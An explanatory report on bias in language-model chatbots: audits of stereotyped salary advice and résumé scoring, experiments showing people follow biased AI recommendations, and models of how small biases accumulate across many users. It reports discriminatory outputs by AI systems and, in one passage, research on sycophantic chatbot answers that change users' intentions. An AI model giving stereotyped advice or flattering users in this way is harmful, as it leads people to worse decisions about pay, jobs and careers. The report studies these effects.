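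A user's language skills and education can also matter. In a 2024 study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which Eloundou and colleagues summarise, GPT-4 answered multiple-choice questions less accurately when a short profile described the user as having weaker English or less education. The name test did not find such a gap in answer quality between women and men. The users who get less accurate answers may also be less able to spot the errors.

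Kearney and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether clues to a user's identity changed models' answers to questions about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and pay. Race, gender and age all did. Some models applied different standards of care to people of different ethnicities who had the same symptoms. They also recommended lower salaries for applicants who were not White. They recommended higher salaries for women than for men, the opposite of what Sorokovikova and colleagues found.

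Memory could make such clues more important. A chatbot with memory may already have the user's name, job, religion and family situation, while one without it has to infer who is asking from the current conversation. Sorokovikova and colleagues note that they had to describe each person to the model, whereas a chatbot that remembers its users already has the description. Tests that state the user's identity are therefore more realistic than they were in 2023, but they still differ from ordinary use because a remembered fact may affect an answer less than one stated in the request.

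### Hiring and other decisions about people

In audits of third-person fairness, the model judges someone other than the user, and the results differ in direction. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, matched résumés with job descriptions and changed the names. The systems favoured White-associated names in 85% of tests and women's names in 11%.

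These percentages measure how often a group had a statistically significant advantage, which could still be small. They do not mean that 85% of the selected candidates were White. The systems were embedding models, not chatbots. They turn each text into a list of numbers and rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of the job description.

*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An et al., 2025) reports a different pattern in chatbots' models. Five models scored about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned characteristics. They gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores than comparable candidates. If an employer hired everyone above a fixed score, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

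Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) had also found an advantage for women in a wide range of hypothetical decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Eloundou and colleagues put women's odds of a favourable decision at roughly 34% higher than men's, where odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. If a man has a 50% chance of a favourable decision, a woman with the same details has about a 57% chance. If he has a 90% chance, hers is about 92%, so the same bias makes the most difference in borderline cases.

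In some tests, models show little bias in their decisions even when they clearly reproduce the relevant stereotype. According to Eloundou and colleagues, Morehouse and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 associates occupations with genders, but that this did not strongly affect its evaluations of cover letters. Haim and colleagues (2024), by contrast, reported systematic discrimination against women and minorities. So neither a biased word association nor an unbiased result on one task reliably shows whether a model would be biased in hiring.

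### Why the rates differ so much

The studies differ most in the denominators they use. Eloundou and colleagues counted stereotypes across all kinds of requests, while most audits use only questions on which bias seems likely. Suppose that only 1 request in 100 could produce a stereotype, and that the net rate among those requests is 10%. A study of ordinary requests would then report 0.1% and an audit of the sensitive ones would report 10%, and both would be correct measurements of the same model.

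Some researchers deliberately search for the worst cases. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) describes a system that writes questions, scores the answers for bias, and rewrites the questions to find areas where bias is more likely, such as parental care when the user's sex varies. This is a good way to find faults, but the resulting rate applies only to the questions the search arrived at, so multiplying it by the number of ChatGPT users would not show how many of them encounter bias.

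The strength of the clue matters too. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* treats questions that state a group outright as a clear baseline and uses first names to get closer to realistic conversations. A name is a weak signal, because it suggests race, religion and age to varying degrees and sometimes suggests nothing, whereas a sentence such as "I am a 60-year-old woman" states age and gender directly. Which version is more realistic depends on how much the user has told the chatbot, which may be only a name at sign-up but can include explicit details of their identity after months of conversation.

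The measured rate also depends on the form of the answer. A salary is a single number, so a difference of $2,000 is easy to detect and to average over many trials. In a page of career advice, the same bias might appear as a slightly less ambitious list of suggestions, which a rater could easily miss. Forced choices also raise measured rates, because a model that has to pick the doctor or the nurse cannot give the neutral answer it might give in a normal conversation.

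Because of these differences, the right figure for the argument about reach depends on the claim. The rate from random requests suits a claim about all conversations. That rate is far too low for a claim about women who ask what salary to request, where the relevant figures are the gap in salary advice and the number of people who ask. Combining the lowest rate with everyone's conversations, or the highest rate with the total number of users, supports neither claim.

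### Why some audits find the opposite bias

Several audits find that models favor groups that people discriminate against, which we wouldn't expect if models simply copied the prejudices in their training text. The most likely explanation is post-training, in which developers train models to avoid open discrimination. A model that has learned not to score women lower may overcorrect and score them higher. Hofmann and colleagues found that the same kind of training improved what models wrote about race when it was mentioned but left their prejudice against a dialect in place, which fits this explanation.

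It cannot be the whole explanation, because the models in Sorokovikova and colleagues' study had been through post-training and were given the applicant's gender, yet they still advised women to ask for less. The difference may come from the task. A request to accept or reject a candidate resembles a textbook case of discrimination, which post-training probably covers. A request for a salary figure looks like a question of fact, and a model may answer it from text that reflects the real gap in pay. Neither study tests this directly. Salary recommendations also do not always favor men, since Kearney and colleagues found that models recommended higher salaries for women.

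Averages can hide opposite biases within a group. In An and colleagues' résumé study, comparing all women with all men shows an advantage for women but doesn't reveal the penalty for Black men. A company that checked only for discrimination against women would conclude that its system was safe.

The argument about reach holds only if a chatbot's stereotypes lean the same way from one conversation to the next. They often do within a single task and model, as in ChatGPT's résumés for younger women. The direction changes across tasks, so no single figure can describe how biased a chatbot is against women. Opposite biases also don't necessarily cancel out for the people affected. A woman who asks for too low a salary because of a chatbot's advice is no better off when another employer's software scores a different woman's résumé too generously.

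## Do biased answers change what people decide?

In laboratory experiments, people who see biased advice from an AI usually shift towards it, and sometimes their choices match the AI's bias almost exactly. In real work, however, professional recruiters in Denmark who looked at an AI's list of candidates contacted a more balanced group than the AI had picked. None of these studies measured whether a stereotyped chatbot answer affected a real salary, job or degree, so the premise that such answers change decisions rests on evidence from similar situations.

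A biased answer can affect people's decisions in several ways. A recruiter may follow a chatbot's advice about whom to interview. A manager may send out a reference letter without removing a stereotype that the chatbot wrote into it. Repeated biased answers may change what someone believes about a group, and members of that group may come to expect less for themselves. Researchers have tested the first possibility, that people follow the advice, much more thoroughly than the others.

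### An experiment on shortlisting applicants

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States who shortlisted job applicants with an AI's help. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two applicants were White and two came from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth had experience suited to a different job, which let the researchers catch participants who weren't reading the résumés. The main applicants were all men, and their names and memberships, such as the Black Student Union, signalled their race.

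The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias. Participants first chose without any recommendations. They then did three more rounds in random order. In one, the AI favoured neither group; in another, it moderately favoured one group; and in a third, it recommended only that group. The moderate bias copied the racial bias of three real language models that rank résumés. Some participants saw biases that fit American stereotypes about who holds well-paid jobs, and others saw the reverse.

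Each shortlist had three places, so one of the two groups always had a majority. The table gives the estimated share of shortlists on which White applicants had the majority. The well-paid jobs included sales engineer and nurse practitioner, and the low-paid ones included housekeeper and usher.

| What the AI recommended | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 41% |
| Both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
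| Mostly White applicants (about 75% of the time) | 75% | 70% |
| Only White applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly the other group (about 75% of the time) | 25% | 23% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

Without the AI, or with a balanced one, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the AI moderately favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, at a rate not significantly different from the AI's. They followed the AI slightly less closely only when all its recommendations were for one group. An AI that favoured Black applicants for well-paid jobs moved choices about as much as one that favoured White applicants.

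### What the 90% figure means

When the AI recommended a single group for well-paid jobs, that group had two of the three places on up to 90% of shortlists. Reports of the study often say that people followed the biased AI "up to 90% of the time", but the figure applies only to these cases and isn't the group's share of interviews.

The effect on each applicant was smaller than one might expect from the 90% figure. The researchers dropped any round in which a participant picked the unqualified applicant, so every remaining shortlist included three of the four qualified applicants. With no AI, each of the four had about a 75% chance of an interview. When the AI recommended only White applicants for a well-paid job, a White applicant's chance rose to about 95% and the others' fell to about 55%. That drop of 20 percentage points is still a serious disadvantage for an equally qualified applicant.

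Some accounts of the 90% figure are also inaccurate. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes the participants as recruiters, but they were members of the public who signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) links the 90% to a moderately biased AI, for which the actual figure was about 75%.

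The design probably made the AI more influential than it would be in an office. The applicants were equally good, so participants could use the recommendation to break a tie without losing anything. An employer who hires a weaker candidate because of an AI has to work with that person. Some participants were also inattentive, choosing the unqualified applicant in 15% of rounds. But real recruiters skim applications too, and the researchers set the four-minute limit to match their pace. Closely matched applicants must also be common when hundreds of people apply for one job.

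### Recruiters at work

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied 58,765 real vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, an AI listed 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through the list before doing their own search, or skip it. They contacted about 23 people per job on average.

Kaya and Bogers measured balance by dividing women's chance of selection by men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances. If Jobindex had simply contacted the AI's top picks, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the AI's list and 0.85 for those who looked at it first. Among the candidates this second group took from the list, the ratio was 0.79, so they had corrected part of the AI's bias. In their own searches afterwards, it was 0.88.

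This is the strongest evidence here against the idea that people simply pass on an AI's bias. But recruiters chose when to look at the list, so it doesn't prove that seeing the list made them fairer. The AI's own top picks were slightly more balanced for the jobs where recruiters looked (0.71) than for all jobs (0.70), which suggests that the two sets of jobs differed. The ratio also compares women and men across the whole database, whether or not they suit the job, so a month with many vacancies for plumbers would lower it even if no one discriminated.

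It is also unclear how the recruiters corrected the lean. Kaya and Bogers suggest that they may have been aiming for diversity, perhaps subconsciously, but Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and genders. The recruiters may simply have judged experience differently from the AI, which had learned partly from data from when names and photos were visible. The AI matched CVs to vacancies and didn't converse with anyone. Jobindex also doesn't know who got the jobs.

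The recruiters could reject the whole list and search 180,000 other CVs, whereas participants in Wilson and colleagues' American experiment had to choose from the candidates they were shown. This may explain much of the contrast between the results. Wilson and colleagues also cite four earlier studies with conflicting findings on whether people amplify an AI's bias or reduce it.

### Why people accept a wrong answer

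Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated system's answer instead of checking it against the evidence. An early set of experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) showed that it can affect people even when the evidence is in plain view.

In two experiments, participants played doctors who had to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. If a sample had more dark cells than light ones, for example, the patient had the disease. Some participants also saw labels from a pretend AI, which always mislabelled samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light but got the rest right. In the first experiment, with 169 students, those with the AI misjudged an average of 2.2 of the ten samples it mislabelled, compared with 0.7 for those without it. In the second, with 199 people, the error rates were 35% with the AI and 6% without it.

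Most people therefore didn't copy most of the errors. The results varied so much between participants that some must have copied nearly all the wrong labels and others almost none. Errors became more common as the task went on, perhaps because people got tired or because they came to trust the labels after seeing a run of correct ones.

People's trust in AI also affects how much its answers influence them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) had people judge whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad overall, then showed them another answer and let them change their own. People switched 33% of the time when an AI's answer differed from theirs, and 11% of the time when another person's did. When the researchers swapped the labels, people switched 32% of the time for human answers labelled as an AI's,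 and 17% for AI answers labelled as a human's. Most of the AI's extra influence on these choices therefore came from the label.

That trust can be reasonable. If an AI is right more often than you are, following it will usually improve your answers, sometimes even when you can't tell why it disagrees with you. The risk is that its errors are systematic. If a chatbot is excellent at tax questions, its user may also come to trust its advice on what salary a woman should request.

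### Does the bias outlast the conversation?

Vicente and Matute also had participants continue without the AI. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI still misjudged 18% of the misleading samples, compared with 5% of those who had never had it. In the third, with 197 people, the error rate fell only from 37% with the AI to 33% without it. People who had used the AI also tended to apply its mistake to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

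Vicente and Matute describe this as a long-term influence, but the unaided part came straight after the assisted part, so the experiments show only that the habit lasts for minutes. A case study by Kwong and colleagues, which Vicente and Matute describe in a later paper, hints that the influence may last longer. Clinicians who repeatedly saw a model's predictions changed how they made decisions, apparently because they had worked out what the predictions were based on.

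Glickman and Sharot tested whether a bias can pass from people to an AI and on to other people. In their first group, 50 people called 53% of the sets of faces "more sad", though the correct share was 50%. An image-recognition program trained on those answers classified 65% of the sets as "more sad". Another 50 people called 50% of the sets "more sad" before working with the program. When they worked with it, giving each answer before seeing the program's, their share averaged 56% and reached 61% by the end. A similar chain made up only of people produced no significant increase.

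The researchers call this a feedback loop that can snowball, but they tested only one round of it and didn't train a second program on the more biased answers. The program magnified the bias mainly because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate answers with a 3% bias, it reproduced that bias without magnifying it.

Another of their experiments involved a social stereotype. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, made pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men. The researchers showed some of their 100 participants these pictures, three at a time for a second and a half, and showed the others abstract patterns. Before and after, everyone looked at sets of six faces and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. Those who saw the generated pictures chose the White man 32% of the time beforehand and 38% afterwards.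 In the comparison group, the figure went from 28% to 27%.

Six percentage points is a noticeable change for such brief exposure, and the pictures contained no advice or argument. But the participants were guessing strangers' jobs soon after seeing the pictures. Glickman and Sharot say that further research must establish how long the effect lasts. If it fades within an hour, the harm depends on how often people see such pictures, but the effect could exceed six points if it builds up over years.

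Their work also suggests that learning a bias can have a much weaker effect than copying an answer. In a task with moving dots, an algorithm overstated the share moving right by about 25 percentage points. People's own estimates, made before they saw the algorithm's, drifted by about 2 points in the main experiment and 5 in a longer one. An accurate algorithm improved people's judgement by a similar amount relative to where they had started, so the same kind of influence could spread corrections as well as stereotypes. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the effects were equal. Asking users whether a chatbot has swayed them is therefore a poor way to find out.

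### Drafts and lowered expectations

A text drafted by a chatbot can pass a stereotype on to its reader without changing the user's mind. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite Wan and colleagues (2023), who found that language models wrote warmer reference letters for women than for men but put less emphasis on the women's achievements. A busy professor might notice nothing wrong with a kind letter and send it. Whether the student loses a place depends on how much the professor edits the letter and how the university reads it.

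Working with AI may also change how people think. As evidence, Wilson and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about social media with an AI assistant. A user who asks for a draft may not have a firm opinion yet, and so may be easily swayed by the model's framing.

The evidence that stereotyped answers make people expect less for themselves is weaker. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied 20 South Koreans from universities outside Seoul, whom many employers and acquaintances regard as less able than graduates of Seoul universities. The participants got language models to produce stereotypes about people like them. They reported stress and negative thoughts about their group, but also a sense of power from helping to protect others.

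Those sessions were unlike ordinary use because the participants went looking for insults and the researchers had selected people already hurt by the stereotype. A student who asks a chatbot which courses to take may see one mildly discouraging answer and not recognise it as a stereotype. That could hurt less, or do more damage because the student takes it as a fair assessment.

Kim and colleagues also point to stereotype threat, the theory that people do worse on a task when something reminds them of a stereotype about their group. In the standard example, women score lower on a mathematics test after hearing that women are bad at mathematics. Psychologists dispute how strong the effect is. Even if it is real, a lower score on one test does not show that a woman would decide to give up engineering.

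Some people may accept an AI's discouragement too readily. In the experiments in *For Me or Against Me?*, people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer, and accepted it more, when it came from an AI than when it came from a human. If that is also true of advice, a woman told by a chatbot that a salary is out of her range may be less inclined to argue than if a colleague had said it. But the experiments tested decisions, which are harder to ignore than advice.

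Kitahara and Yamaguchi told six language models to play job seekers of different races. They report a "chilling effect", in which the simulated job seekers who were not White expressed less interest when job advertisements used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". This result shows how the models portray applicants, but we cannot infer from it that any real person lowered their ambitions or was put off applying.

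### What makes people more careful

Warning people about AI errors helps only partly. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, repeated the tissue task with different messages at the start. In the first experiment, with 175 students, those who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misjudged 13% of the misleading samples. Those who read that 80% were correct misjudged 20%, and those who read neither message misjudged 29%. The difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether stressing the errors works better than stating the accuracy.

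In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general message that AI can be biased and make mistakes cut the error rate from about 30% to 17%. When participants then worked without the AI, the rates were about 28% for those who hadn't seen the message and 14% for those who had. But in a third experiment, with 243 people, participants who were warned still made more errors than people who had no AI. The warnings also didn't significantly change how people judged the new, ambiguous samples. Chatbots already display a notice that they can make mistakes, but it probably has less effect than these messages did, because users see it every day, while the participants read theirs just before the task.

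Noticing that an AI makes mistakes is not enough either, because it doesn't tell people which of its other answers to distrust. In the third of the 2023 experiments, 81% of participants said they had spotted mistakes by the AI, and many relied on it anyway. In the warning study, the students who got no information about accuracy estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than the other groups' estimates, yet they copied the most errors.

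Recognising that an AI is biased may help more. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of German and Turkish job applicants by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which people relied less on an AI once they noticed its bias. This protection was uneven in Wilson and colleagues' own results. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, an AI that fully matched the usual stereotypes moved choices by only 4% on average, while one that fully reversed them moved choices by 49%. People may guard against prejudices they have heard about but miss ones they don't expect, such as ChatGPT's tendency to make women younger in invented résumés.

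University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious links between, for example, race and status. In the study's paper, taking the test first changed the overall pattern of choices, but none of the specific comparisons behind the 13% was statistically significant. Companies would need stronger evidence to train recruiters this way.

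Expertise does not reliably protect people from biased advice. Hiring experience made no clear difference in Wilson and colleagues' study, though few participants can have been experts. Vicente and Matute (2023) describe an experiment by Adam and colleagues on responses to mental health emergencies, in which biased recommendations strongly influenced both experts and laypeople. Practice didn't help in the tissue task, where people who had first judged 40 samples alone, with few errors, misjudged 37% of the misleading ones once the AI was introduced. Kaya and Bogers cite Dell'Acqua (2022), who found that experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality AI, because they stopped paying attention. This may become a bigger problem as chatbots improve, since users will have fewer reasons to check the answers.

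Spending more time and effort on a decision may reduce bias. At Jobindex, among recruiters who searched alone, the ratio of women's chances to men's was 0.69 for the CVs they saw in passing and 0.81 for the people they contacted, whom they had usually considered longest. Kaya and Bogers suspect that busy periods, when recruiters must spend less time on each job, partly explain why the ratio rose and fell, but they did not test this by varying the time.

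A review by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Vicente and Matute, found that adding explanations to an AI's advice made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. This matters for chatbots because they explain nearly everything they recommend. Users can check a good explanation, but a fluent one can also make a stereotype seem like a valid reason for the recommendation.

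### From the laboratory to a chatbot user

Most of these experiments used simulated AI that gave one-word answers to participants who had little at stake. Chatbot users choose to ask, usually about something they care about, and can ask again or look elsewhere. Only some of these differences reduce the effect of biased answers on people's decisions.

People with something at stake should be more careful. Someone about to name a salary has more reason to check the figure than a volunteer has to study invented tissue samples. But people tend to ask chatbots questions they can't answer themselves. The volunteers could see which cells were more numerous, while a graduate in her first negotiation often doesn't know what the men in the same job earn.

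Asking a chatbot the same question again protects against random errors much better than against bias. If it suggests a low salary because the user is a woman, it may well do so again tomorrow. Other sources are a better check. A salary survey or a colleague can show that the figure is low, much as the Danish recruiters could search beyond the AI's list. Other sources help less with questions such as "Would I make a good engineer?", which no survey answers.

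People may also ask a chatbot to confirm what they already think. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues. They found that flattering answers can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and more trusting of the chatbot. Although the study is about flattery, it shows that chatbot answers can change what people intend to do in their own lives. A flattering chatbot might encourage a woman who already wants to be an engineer, but it might also reassure one who has ruled out engineering because of a stereotype she learned at school.

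The laboratory evidence shows that biased answers can influence users' decisions, but it doesn't give us a percentage we can apply to chatbot users. The 90% comes from ties between equal candidates and the 33% from quick judgements of faces, whereas a decision about a career involves parents, money, grades and months of thought. A biased answer could plausibly have a large effect on a single choice of a number, such as what salary to request. One answer probably has very little effect on a choice of profession, and nobody has measured the effect of hundreds.

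To measure the effect of biased salary advice, researchers could randomly give some users a corrected version of a chatbot and others the existing one, then compare the salaries they asked for and received. This would avoid deliberately giving anyone worse advice than they get now. A developer could run such a test more easily than outsiders, but it would need users' consent and a way to learn what happened after the conversation.

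## How does a small bias add up across many users, and compared with what?

ChatGPT handled 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. If 0.1% of its answers contained a stereotype, that would be 2.5 million stereotyped answers a day. Most of them would change nothing, because they would appear in a bedtime story or the user would ignore them. Some of the others would lead to a decision that the user would have made anyway, on the advice of an equally prejudiced friend. An estimate of the harm that the chatbot adds has to leave out both kinds of answer.

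### The formula

The five premises of the argument fit into one line:

Net harm = N × q × h × (b × e − b₀ × e₀)

N is the number of users, q is the number of decision-related questions each of them asks, b is the share of answers that are biased, e is the chance that a biased answer changes the decision, and h is the average harm when it does. The values b₀ and e₀ are the equivalents of b and e for whatever the chatbot replaced, such as a friend, a website or the user's own hunch.

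If a tenth of the chatbot's 2.5 million stereotyped answers a day bear on a decision, that is 250,000 answers. If 5% of those change the decision, the chatbot would change 12,500 decisions a day, or about 4.6 million a year.

Both of those fractions are assumptions. Roughly a tenth of all ChatGPT messages concern a personal choice, but nobody has shown that stereotypes are as common in those messages as in the rest. Almost no decisions would change if the stereotypes all turned up in stories, but 125,000 a day would change if they all turned up in career advice. The 5% is a guess, and the total would be 2,500 a day at 1% or 50,000 at 20%.

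In the name-swap test by Eloundou and colleagues, 0.1% was a ceiling on how often the user's name tips the answer towards a stereotype. It applies only to chats where ChatGPT knows the name, which were about 15% of the total, rather than to every message. Counting only those chats cuts 12,500 to about 1,900. But the 0.1% leaves out stereotypes that women and men both receive, and those that dialect or a passing remark sets off, so the total for all kinds of bias could be much higher.

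Some biases shift almost every answer by a small amount. Suppose that a chatbot advises every woman to ask for 5% less pay than a man with the same record. A million women who earn about $60,000 a year follow the advice, and each dollar less that a person asks for lowers their pay by 20 cents. Each woman then loses $600 a year, for a total of $600 million. These numbers are invented too, but they show why a low rate of stereotyped answers isn't reassuring on questions about pay, where b can be close to 100% while the harm to each person stays small.

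Dividing the formula by N gives the harm per user, which doesn't depend on N. If ChatGPT's audience doubles and nothing else changes, total harm doubles, but Mary's risk of getting bad career advice stays the same. If the old source did more harm than the chatbot does, the bracket is negative and each new user reduces the total.

### What the chatbot replaced

Whether the bracketed term is positive or negative depends on b₀ and e₀. In the table, only the source that the chatbot replaced varies. The chatbot always receives 250 million decision-related messages a day, 0.1% of its answers are biased, and each biased answer has a 5% chance of changing the decision.

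| Source replaced | b₀ | e₀ | Decisions the old source would have changed per day | Effect of switching to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unbiased salary survey | 0% | any | 0 | 12,500 more |
| A friend as biased and as persuasive as the chatbot | 0.1% | 5% | 12,500 | no change |
| A friend twice as biased but a quarter as persuasive | 0.2% | 1.25% | 6,250 | 6,250 more |
| A friend ten times as biased but half as persuasive | 1% | 2.5% | 62,500 | 50,000 fewer |

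In the third row, the chatbot has half the friend's bias but still does more harm, because people follow it more often. It would do less harm only if its lower bias more than offset its greater persuasiveness. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people switched to an AI's answer three times as often as to another person's. If that held for career advice, a chatbot would need less than a third of a friend's bias to do less harm. People would also follow the chatbot's good advice more often, but this formula doesn't include that benefit.

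The right baseline depends on what advice each user would otherwise have had. One student would have seen a trained careers adviser, while another would have had only an uncle with strong views. People also ask chatbots things they would never have asked anybody, and in those cases b₀ and e₀ describe the user's own preconceptions. For example, a girl who already believes that engineering is for boys can be put off it without any adviser's influence.

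Sometimes a chatbot's judgment doesn't replace a person's. A manager who reads a chatbot's assessment of an employee still has his own prejudices, and the chatbot's bias may add to them. In that case, the chatbot's effect should be counted in full, without subtracting the effect of human bias.

### One adviser or a thousand

So far the formula has used a known value for the chatbot's bias, but nobody knows before a model's release how biased it will be on a particular question. Concentration matters more when the bias is uncertain.

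Suppose each adviser's bias against women is a random draw, measured as how many percentage points less likely women are than men to hear encouraging advice. The draws average 2 points, with a standard deviation (a measure of their spread around the average) of 5 points. In one country, everyone consults the same adviser. In another, clients are divided equally among 1,000 independent advisers.

The expected bias is 2 points in both countries. The difference is in how far the national average might stray from that. For independent draws, the standard deviation of the average is the standard deviation of one draw divided by the square root of the number of draws:

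5 / √1,000 ≈ 0.16

With 1,000 advisers, the national average bias will almost certainly fall between 1.5 and 2.5 points. With one adviser, it could fall far outside that range. If the draws follow a bell curve, there is about a one-in-six chance that the bias exceeds 7 points, and about a one-in-three chance that it is below zero, meaning that it favours women.

Concentration alone therefore makes good and bad draws matter more, in equal measure, even if the single adviser is no worse on average than any of the thousand. If harm is proportional to bias, the good and bad draws balance in expectation, and someone who cares only about expected harm should be indifferent between the two countries. But a bias of 10 points could do more than five times the harm of a bias of 2, for example if it leaves a profession with no women for girls to ask about it. Many people would also accept a slightly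 worse average to avoid a small chance of a disaster.

A single client faces the same risk in either country, because each adviser's bias comes from the same distribution. But in the first country all clients do well or badly together, and a client who gets bad advice has nobody else to ask.

The comparison makes human advisers look better than they are, though, because a thousand of them are not independent. They grew up with much the same films, textbooks and jokes. If the correlation between any two advisers' biases is 0.25, the standard deviation of their average is about 2.5 points, and adding more advisers hardly reduces it. Replacing those thousand people with one chatbot would double the standard deviation, whereas replacing a thousand independent advisers would multiply it by about 30.

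### Small effects and big populations

Psychologists had a similar dispute a decade ago about how small effects of human prejudice add up across many people. It concerned the implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious bias. Scores on the test predict discriminatory behaviour only weakly. For tests about Black and White people, one review found an average correlation of 0.236 and another found 0.148, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

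Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) argued in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects* that even the lower figure is large enough to matter, because a weak effect can reach many people at once or the same person many times. Using data on police stops in New York, they calculated that the gap between stops of Black and White people would shrink by 9,976 a year, or 5.7% of all stops, if every officer scored one standard deviation below the average on the test instead of one above it.

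They also borrowed an example from a medical trial, in which aspirin cut the rate of heart attacks among male doctors from 2.16% to 1.27%. That is a correlation of only 0.035, but across some 46 million American men aged 50 or over it would mean about 420,000 fewer heart attacks in five years. They added that American courts can already treat effects this small as a warning sign of discrimination. Courts can do so when one group succeeds less than 80% as often as another, and if only one applicant in ten succeeds, that gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.04.

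Oswald and colleagues, who produced the lower estimate, were not persuaded. Their reply, *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, concludes that the test is not a good predictor of discrimination however one codes the data. The two groups disagree less about individuals than it may seem, since Greenwald and colleagues also warn against using the test to pick out people who are likely to discriminate. They disagree about whether a weak correlation can support a claim about a large total effect.

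The aspirin example is the stronger part of Greenwald and colleagues' case, because a randomised trial had shown that the pills caused the reduction. Once a cause is established, it is fair to multiply its effect by the population. The police figure is based on a correlation, which does not show that lowering officers' scores would change whom they stop. It also compares two extreme police forces that no training course could produce, and uses differences between precincts as a proxy for differences between officers.

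Claims about chatbots have the same problem as the police example. A large audience multiplies the uncertainty along with the effect. If the chance that a biased answer changes a decision is somewhere between 0 and 10%, the 12,500 in the worked example could be anywhere from 0 to 25,000. Adding a billion users would not narrow that range in percentage terms.

### When the same person meets the bias again and again

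Greenwald and colleagues also give a formula for repeated exposure. Suppose that someone must get through k occasions without a setback, and has a probability p of getting through each. The chance of getting through them all is p to the power k. If p is 99% for the majority and 98% for a minority, the gap after 25 occasions is

0.99²⁵ − 0.98²⁵ = 0.7778 − 0.6035 = 0.1743,

or about 17 percentage points, from a difference of one point on each occasion.

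That result treats every setback as final. That might be true of a school career that one expulsion can end, but a job search is closer to the opposite, since one offer is enough. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with fictitious applicants, those with White-sounding names needed to send about 10 résumés to get a callback and those with Black-sounding names about 15, according to NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*. If each application is an independent try, 10 applications give the first group a 65% chance of at least one callback and the second group 50%. After 50 applications, the chances are 99% and 97%. Sending many more applications therefore nearly closes the gap, provided that the employers do not all reject the same person.

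Under Greenwald and colleagues' formula, harm also doesn't grow faster than use. The gap rises from 4.7 points after 5 occasions to 17.4 after 25, so five times the exposure does less than four times the harm. Repetition would do disproportionate harm only if each biased answer made the next one more persuasive. That is plausible for beliefs, since a student may dismiss one hint that nursing would suit her better than medicine but start to believe it by the thirtieth. No experiment described so far has followed people long enough to test this.

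### Careers

Promotion is the best-known case of a small bias growing large. In 1996 Martell, Lane and Emrich simulated a company that had several levels of management and promoted the people with the best performance ratings. Women's ratings were slightly lower than men's, which was enough to leave men with a clear majority at the top.

In a simplified version, suppose gender accounts for 1% of the variation in ratings, and the company promotes the top tenth of a pool that is half women. Women will be about 41% of those promoted, because a high cut-off magnifies a small difference in averages. If those promoted receive new ratings with the same bias, and the company again promotes the top tenth, women's share falls to about 33%. After a third round it is about a quarter. The disadvantage in women's odds of reaching the top compounds with each round, but each round affects fewer people because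 fewer remain.

Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich (2007), in *Simulating Gender Stratification*, tested how a small bias adds up in simulated companies of three sizes, the largest with 27,531 managers on seven levels. Women tended to do worse in larger companies, where a manager has to win more contests to reach the top. But even a 5% bias, the stronger of the two they tried, left women with more of the upper posts than the researchers' target of 17%. Women's share of chief executives in the largest company fell to 5% only when the researchers combined that bias with a split between "line" jobs, which lead to the top, and "staff" jobs, which mostly don't.

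Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, rebuilt the 1996 simulation and found that men's advantage appeared only under special conditions. It required decades of ordinary promotion rounds, a constant gap in average ratings, equally varied ratings among women and among men, and a low, steady rate of people leaving at random. The bias mattered less when leaving depended more on performance. Differences between women and men in how widely their ratings varied could matter more than the gap in averages. The researchers suggest that developing talent and recognising high performers might do more for women than programmes to reduce bias in evaluations.

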